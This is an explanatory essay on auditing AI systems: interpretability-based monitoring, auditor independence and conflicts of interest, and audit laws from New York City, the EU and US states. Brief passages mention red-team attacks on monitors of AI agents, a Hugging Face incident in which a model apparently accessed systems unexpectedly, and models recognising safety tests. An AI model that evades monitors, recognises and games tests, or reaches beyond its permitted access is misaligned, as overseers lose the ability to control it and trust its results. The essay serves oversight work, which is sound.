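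However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description can help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behaviour changed as the description implied. They also released their code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test the technique, but not the results for Claude.

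These readings are also possible only if somebody has kept the model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. The available tools might not have settled much anyway. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had written that most existing techniques struggled with large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning.

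Developers have since begun to use internal readings in their everyday monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal system, followed by an AI reviewer, two stages of automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. Anthropic also bases some of its monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team considers them not yet reliable enough as a primary line of defence. For now, an auditor can treat a worrying reading as a reason to investigate, but cannot certify a model just because its readings look clean.

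## Auditor independence and oversight

The methods described so far assume an auditor who wants to find problems and is free to report them. Suppose an auditor tests the imaginary chatbot with fresh requests and a large enough sample, and finds that it meets its limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000. Suppose the developer also paid for the audit, excluded the search tool from it, and will decide next month whether to hire the auditor again. Even if every figure in the report is right, readers cannot tell which tests the auditor avoided or whether it would have reported a failure as plainly.

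### How auditors lose their independence

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. Each kind of control can weaken an audit differently. All four researchers belong to organisations that work on AI evaluation, so they have an interest in how the field develops.

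An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason not to upset the client. A developer that chooses its auditor can also benefit from luck, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has an independent 30% chance of missing the flaw in a safeguard. A developer that privately hires three and publishes only the best report has a 66% chance of getting a clean one (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66).

A developer that controls the scope of an audit can steer the auditor away from known weaknesses. A developer that controls access can also influence what the auditor reports, because the auditor knows that a harsh report may mean being refused access next time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

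Friendship, like money, can compromise an auditor's independence. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says auditors with a desk and a badge start going to staff drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who also runs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them at a distance would make their audits worse.

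### What changed after Enron

Financial auditors have faced these problems for much longer. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using partnerships to hide its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work in 2000, so a serious dispute over the accounts would have put both fees at risk.

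When Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, American accountants largely regulated themselves, and the big firms reviewed one another's quality controls. The next month, Enron's auditor, Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest review, conducted by its competitor Deloitte & Touche.

Congress responded that year with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards and can fine or bar firms that break them. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years. They select audits and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. Fees from listed companies fund most of the board's budget, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, appoints its members and approves its rules.

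The act also requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, a job that executives had often controlled. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to someone else after five years.

Audited companies still pay their auditors, however, so auditors still have an incentive to be lenient. Inspection has made poor work easier to discover and riskier for the auditor, but inspectors still find serious faults in audits by large firms. Inspecting AI audits would be harder, because AI has no shared rules as detailed as those of accounting.

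### Changing who pays

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes that developers pay fees into a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors, help fund them and assign them to developers. A developer then couldn't shop for a lenient auditor or threaten to take its business elsewhere.

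An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this approach. Industrial plants there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the changes were made together, the experiment does not show how much the new payment system achieved by itself. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much simpler than judging whether a model is deceptive.

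The American proposal has its own gap because developers could choose whether to join. Neutral assignment also requires several capable auditors. Government oversight could replace commercial pressure with political pressure, which is a real concern because the proposal itself describes growing partisan influence on federal agencies.

Another remedy is to limit how much an auditor earns from one client. The international code of ethics for accountants requires safeguards when a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row. An AI evaluator paid only by developers would need at least seven clients to stay under a strict 15% cap, and few could find that many among the leading developers.

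A cap on fees would also not cover donations, on which several evaluators rely. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted gifts, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026. It refuses money that would give a donor editorial control, and it bars staff from evaluating a company in which they or their spouses have a significant financial interest.

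Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and its largest disclosed group of industry donors worked for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Sceptics could therefore suspect it of being too harsh on OpenAI as easily as too lenient. The percentages count only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so a donor who had left Anthropic but kept a large shareholding would not be included.

### Rules for people, contracts and firms

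Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. The wait makes a job offer from the audited company less tempting during an audit, and it stops former employees from judging work they helped to produce. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also suggest cooling-off periods, but to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets to a competitor.

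These waits shrink an already small pool of available experts, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at the companies that build them. A narrower rule could let former employees explain how a system works but bar them from helping decide whether it passes. When American heart associations write medical guidelines, they similarly let experts with ties to a relevant drug company join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

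Publishing the contract would let readers see who set the scope, who could remove evidence and who could end the work. It would not loosen any of those restrictions, so Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors. When an American listed company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change and describe any recent disagreements with the old one. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to quietly drop a critical evaluator.

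Accreditation would set minimum qualifications for auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers, with endorsements for specialities, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the same subject. Accreditation shows that an auditor is able to do good work, but it doesn't ensure that a particular audit is good. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron failed even though the firm had plenty of qualified accountants.

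For that reason, Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Some of these researchers work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which it would supervise. It would need to see confidential evidence, which creates another way for secrets to leak, and it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors.

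### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have meanwhile written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, and Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs it. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. It requires that the developer have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts, including some shareholdings. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

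Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several gaps in the standard:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation. It does not ask about recent jobs, finished consulting work or pending offers. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.
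- **Control by a competitor.** Evaluators must disclose a competitor's shareholding, but the rule against control covers only the developer under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire.
- **Future access.** The standard does not deal with an evaluator's fear that a critical report will cost it the next invitation.
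- **Donors.** An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The checklist's question about simultaneous employment has already missed one conflict of interest. During METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, a member of METR's team was discussing a job with the company, but the answer to the question was still "No". METR disclosed the talks in its report, although the checklist did not require it to. A less candid evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

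The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter than AEF-1 in some respects. Under its conditions, embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, and their pay should not depend on their findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. These conditions address the fear of losing money or access more directly than AEF-1 does, but they are requests to companies that the forum has no power to enforce.

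### The dispute over METR's role at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an evaluator that could work inside AI companies, and compared the role to a bank supervisor's. Gyges (2026) replied a few days later in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job.

Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. The argument rests partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has stated that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

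Gyges also questions METR's finances. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

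The remaining objections are that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor.

In October, Anthropic said its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It argues that outside evaluators are useful because they can examine evidence it will not publish. It was also talking to other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators would make Anthropic less reliant on METR's judgement, but Anthropic would still choose them all.

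Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff write down every potential conflict in full, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would have "materially less trust in the assessment". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) applies the same test to the whole network of evaluators, donors and AI companies, asking how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell.

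METR's published reviews also provide evidence of how it handles pressure. When Anthropic planned changes to its February risk report in response to METR's review, METR published both the original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can check whether it softened its criticism. METR had found part of the report inadequately supported, which is strong evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic writes.

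METR's record is better evidence of its honesty than of its independence. It never claimed the powers of a regulator, and in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* it denied that its first pilots with AI companies provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its later work has been much more substantial, but Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access. METR has not yet made a finding that would force Anthropic to delay an important product, which would be the hardest test of the arrangement.

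### Too few auditors

Small teams have found problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also over three weeks.

But their coverage was narrow. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. METR has placed a team of six at Anthropic. Teams of that size at five developers would require 30 people, nearly its entire staff.

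Models also change faster than auditors can report on them. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on October 20 and November 5. A company that releases a new model every few months may have replaced the one under review by the time customers read the result.

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody else can check that role's work. Few organisations have that range of skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they cannot do themselves.

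General assurance firms could supply some of the missing people. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which would profit from more demand for the AI assurance it sells. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes that assurance professionals know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them. Neither background qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system.

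For the imaginary chatbot, an assurance firm could check whether a safety officer had approved every release and whether the change log was complete. It would probably need specialists to judge whether the model had recognised the safety test. Some firms already combine the two kinds of work. Desai describes a joint product from the American accountants' professional body and the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

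Large firms have their own conflicts of interest, because many also advise companies on adopting AI. Under the forum's conditions, Accenture would have to show that it has no other significant business with Anthropic. Desai makes a related point about firms that evaluate safety controls they helped design.

### Audit washing

Critics use the term audit washing for a weak audit that makes a company look safer than it is. Such an audit can be worse than none, because customers and regulators may relax their own checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

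Audit washing can happen even when the audit report is accurate. A developer could commission a narrow test of its chatbot, pass it and advertise the product as "independently audited". Kalkar and colleagues would therefore bar companies from applying a finding about one version and one use of a model to a whole brand or family of models. Such limits help careful readers, but most customers will probably see only the advertisement.

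A company's defense of its audits would be more convincing if it showed what they had changed. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and to report on their progress. If a company has passed ten audits without changing anything, either its systems were already excellent or its auditors were not thorough.

An inspector could test auditors by giving them a system with deliberately planted flaws and publishing how many each auditor found. An auditor that found only two of twenty flaws might be independent and honest, but its clean reports would deserve little weight.

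## What laws and agreements require, and how audit laws have worked

Most of the auditors described so far can test an AI system only because its developer agreed to it. Two laws require independent audits. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose job applicants, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. Lawmakers wrote both before advanced chatbots were common, but their results help predict how newer rules for AI developers might work.

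### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must have the tools independently audited every year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates about the tools.

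For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates how often each group advances and compares this with the group that advances most often:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

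In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for these documents, spending up to half an hour on each (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, so these numbers do not show that most employers broke it. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could rent the same tool and have different duties, depending on how each uses the output internally, which outsiders cannot see.

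An employer without a posted audit might therefore have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, be unaware of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding an embarrassing audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied, but not those that had broken the law. When they wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

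The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and an employer's lawyers might consider that a bigger risk than a city fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

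Gerchick and colleagues later collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. Many lacked data on applicants' sex or race. Suppose another 50 applicants in their example had not stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 40 in 150 and the ratio to 0.53. The researchers found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. Some audits also used "test data" in problematic ways. Some employers erased earlier results by posting each new audit at the same web address as the old one, and the city keeps no public archive.

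Auditors also had trouble getting access, because most employers rent their tools and usually neither the employer nor the auditor can examine the model or its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

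DLA Piper reports that the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate. Interviews and demonstrations could help the department determine whether the law covers an employer's tool, because it cannot determine this from a website.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission names the services subject to the strictest rules, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This largely avoids the problem that arises when employers decide for themselves whether an audit law covers them. Each named service must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report.

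A missing report is therefore easy to notice. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) names two such services, Temu and XNXX, that had not published one by December 2025. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a very large search engine in August 2026, so these rules now apply to a leading AI product.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors had avoided some of the most important questions. EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties because the Commission was already investigating them and might have contrary evidence. Holznagel argues that the law allows no such exception, and that audits matter most where a regulator already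 suspects a problem.

For the duties it did audit, EY mostly used the law's wording as its standard and added Meta's own definitions of vague terms. For example, platforms must deal with users' complaints "without undue delay", which Meta defined as 72 hours. An auditor who accepts this definition can check whether Meta meets its deadline, but not whether the deadline is short enough to comply with the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law.

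These definitions were still useful to outsiders. Readers learned, for instance, that Meta treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, a threshold that Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient.

The auditors said much less about algorithms, although much of the concern about large platforms is over what their algorithms recommend. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and other firms included similar disclaimers.

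In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors had checked the same duties at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. In its Facebook audit, EY treated users' self-declared ages as reasonably certain. In its YouTube audit, EY reported that the service distinguished children from adults accurately enough, but gave no method or error rate.

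TikTok's auditor, KPMG, was more candid about a different duty. It said it could not determine whether the controls for changing recommendations had worked properly all year, because it did not have evidence about every change to the system. TikTok received a negative conclusion, while YouTube passed on the basis of claims without supporting figures. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason to reveal less about the limits of their work. Solarova and colleagues could read only the public reports, so the confidential versions may describe more thorough tests.

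An auditor also cannot assume that a platform's explanations of its own system are correct. Solarova and colleagues cite a study that used accounts that had never posted a comment. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts.

The platforms choose their own auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the first round to give a negative opinion on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on this subject and then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some other EU laws require it to protect independence, but X replaced a critical auditor with one that it could expect to withhold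 judgement.

KPMG, one of the auditors, found that results improved in the second round. The share of individual duties with a negative opinion fell from 11% to 6%, although 19 of the 23 services still received a negative opinion overall. The second round also included four new services and the change of auditor at X, so these figures cannot show whether platforms improved their practices or the audits were easier.

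The audits found failures in some duties with fairly specific requirements. Platforms must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of the second-round audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty, more than on any other. An auditor can test it by comparing the reports a platform received with the replies it sent, whereas the duty to assess risks to civic debate has no obvious test.

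By December 2026, companies had published only part of the third round of reports under the Digital Services Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the auditor FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would drive users to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument, but an auditor can only recommend changes.

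Platforms' assessments of their own risks are more selective. X acknowledged in its latest assessment that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but discussed them mostly as content made elsewhere. At the time, X was under investigation over such images from its own chatbot, Grok.

### Rules for AI developers

Newer rules give AI developers four main kinds of duty:

| Duty | Main examples |
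|---|---|
| Publish information | Safety frameworks and reports on new models, under California's law and similar laws in New York and Illinois |
| Keep logs | Automatic records from high-risk systems, under the EU AI Act |
| Report incidents | Reports to authorities under the AI Act, the EU code of practice, and the California and New York laws |
| Submit to outside checks | Yearly audits in Illinois; outside evaluations under the EU code, with exceptions; outside auditors under the White House Accord, which is voluntary |

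The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education and credit decisions. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically, and must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act does not require the logs to be tamper-evident.

After a sale, the provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. If the system causes a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to somebody's health, the provider must tell a national authority, usually within 15 days of learning of it. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

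These duties will start later than planned. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of the duties were due to begin. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

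The amendment delays the chapter of the Act that defines high-risk systems and requires logs. The rules on monitoring and incidents are in another chapter but apply to the same systems, so in practice they should start when the delayed chapter does.

Even then, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, may assess their own compliance. European law will therefore not generally require an independent auditor to test hiring software, though it will require much more evidence about that software than New York City does.

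General-purpose models such as Claude have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. For the most capable models, a developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and track and report serious incidents.

Signatories also agree to have independent evaluators assess these models. They may skip this step if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Most of the resulting documents go to the regulator, and the public may see only summaries.

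### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report before releasing a new or substantially changed model.

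They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, but gives government bodies powers to check their claims. The aim is to learn more about the risks before lawmakers commit to detailed rules that could soon become outdated.

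So far, the law does more to support trust than verification. A company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not have to use any. It can be fined for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the state would first have to discover that the statement was false. The Carnegie report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models.

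New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its new law, SB 315, requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The law also sets rules on what auditors may access, how long companies keep the results and what they publish. The Transparency Coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of this one.

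Two other states are working on the supply of auditors. Under one new law in California, a state agency is to develop standards for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. Another creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI systems. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

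These measures could address some of the weaknesses in auditor independence described earlier. But unless California's standards also cover audit methods, registered auditors could still produce reports that differ as much as those on YouTube and TikTok.

### The White House Accord

The main federal agreement is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September 2026 and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

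The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December, after a meeting with the companies, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
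- **By 31 January 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

The controls are partly a response to the kind of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The published commitment does not define "unexpected", but an auditor could make it checkable by listing the systems a model may access and comparing that list with records of what the model did.

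Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, points out that the Accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Stan adds that the timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor may begin work without knowing what to check the controls against. If each company then writes its own standards, the auditor could end up checking whether a company follows definitions that the company chose, as EY did at Facebook.

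Congress could replace these promises with binding rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. One of them, the SAFE AI Act discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies.

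### Which duties force a measurement

A developer could meet several of these duties with documents alone. Suppose California's law covered the developer of the imaginary chatbot, with its claimed limit of 1 harmful answer in 1,000 requests. The developer would have to publish a framework and a report on the model and be honest in both, but the law does not prescribe a test for this claim, a sample size or a maximum failure rate. The developer could replace the figure with a statement that the chatbot "performed well in safety testing".

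Even a log of a million conversations does not show how often a system fails until somebody grades the answers. The AI Act's monitoring duty comes closer to requiring such a measurement, because providers have to analyse performance data as well as store it. But providers write the monitoring plan themselves, so they have considerable freedom to choose what they measure.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on how hard it looks for them. If 10 million conversations contain 200 serious failures, a developer that reviews a random 1% of them should find about two, and one that reviews half should find about 100. The more careful developer would appear far more dangerous. A regulator can compare the two only if it knows how many conversations each company reviewed. Without that figure, a lack of reported incidents is as hard to interpret as a New York employer's lack of a posted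 audit.

Compulsory audits do not always measure results. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission decides which companies need an audit, but auditors have often accepted the platforms' own definitions and checked procedures instead of results. Local Law 144, by contrast, specifies the statistic that auditors must calculate. They have produced hundreds of ratios that researchers can compare, but employers largely decide whether they need an audit.

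Illinois could combine the strengths of both laws if its auditors run their own tests and report the results in a standard form. If they only check whether a developer followed its published framework, a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The White House Accord's first deadline for outside checks requires even less, since a company can meet it by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet tested anything.
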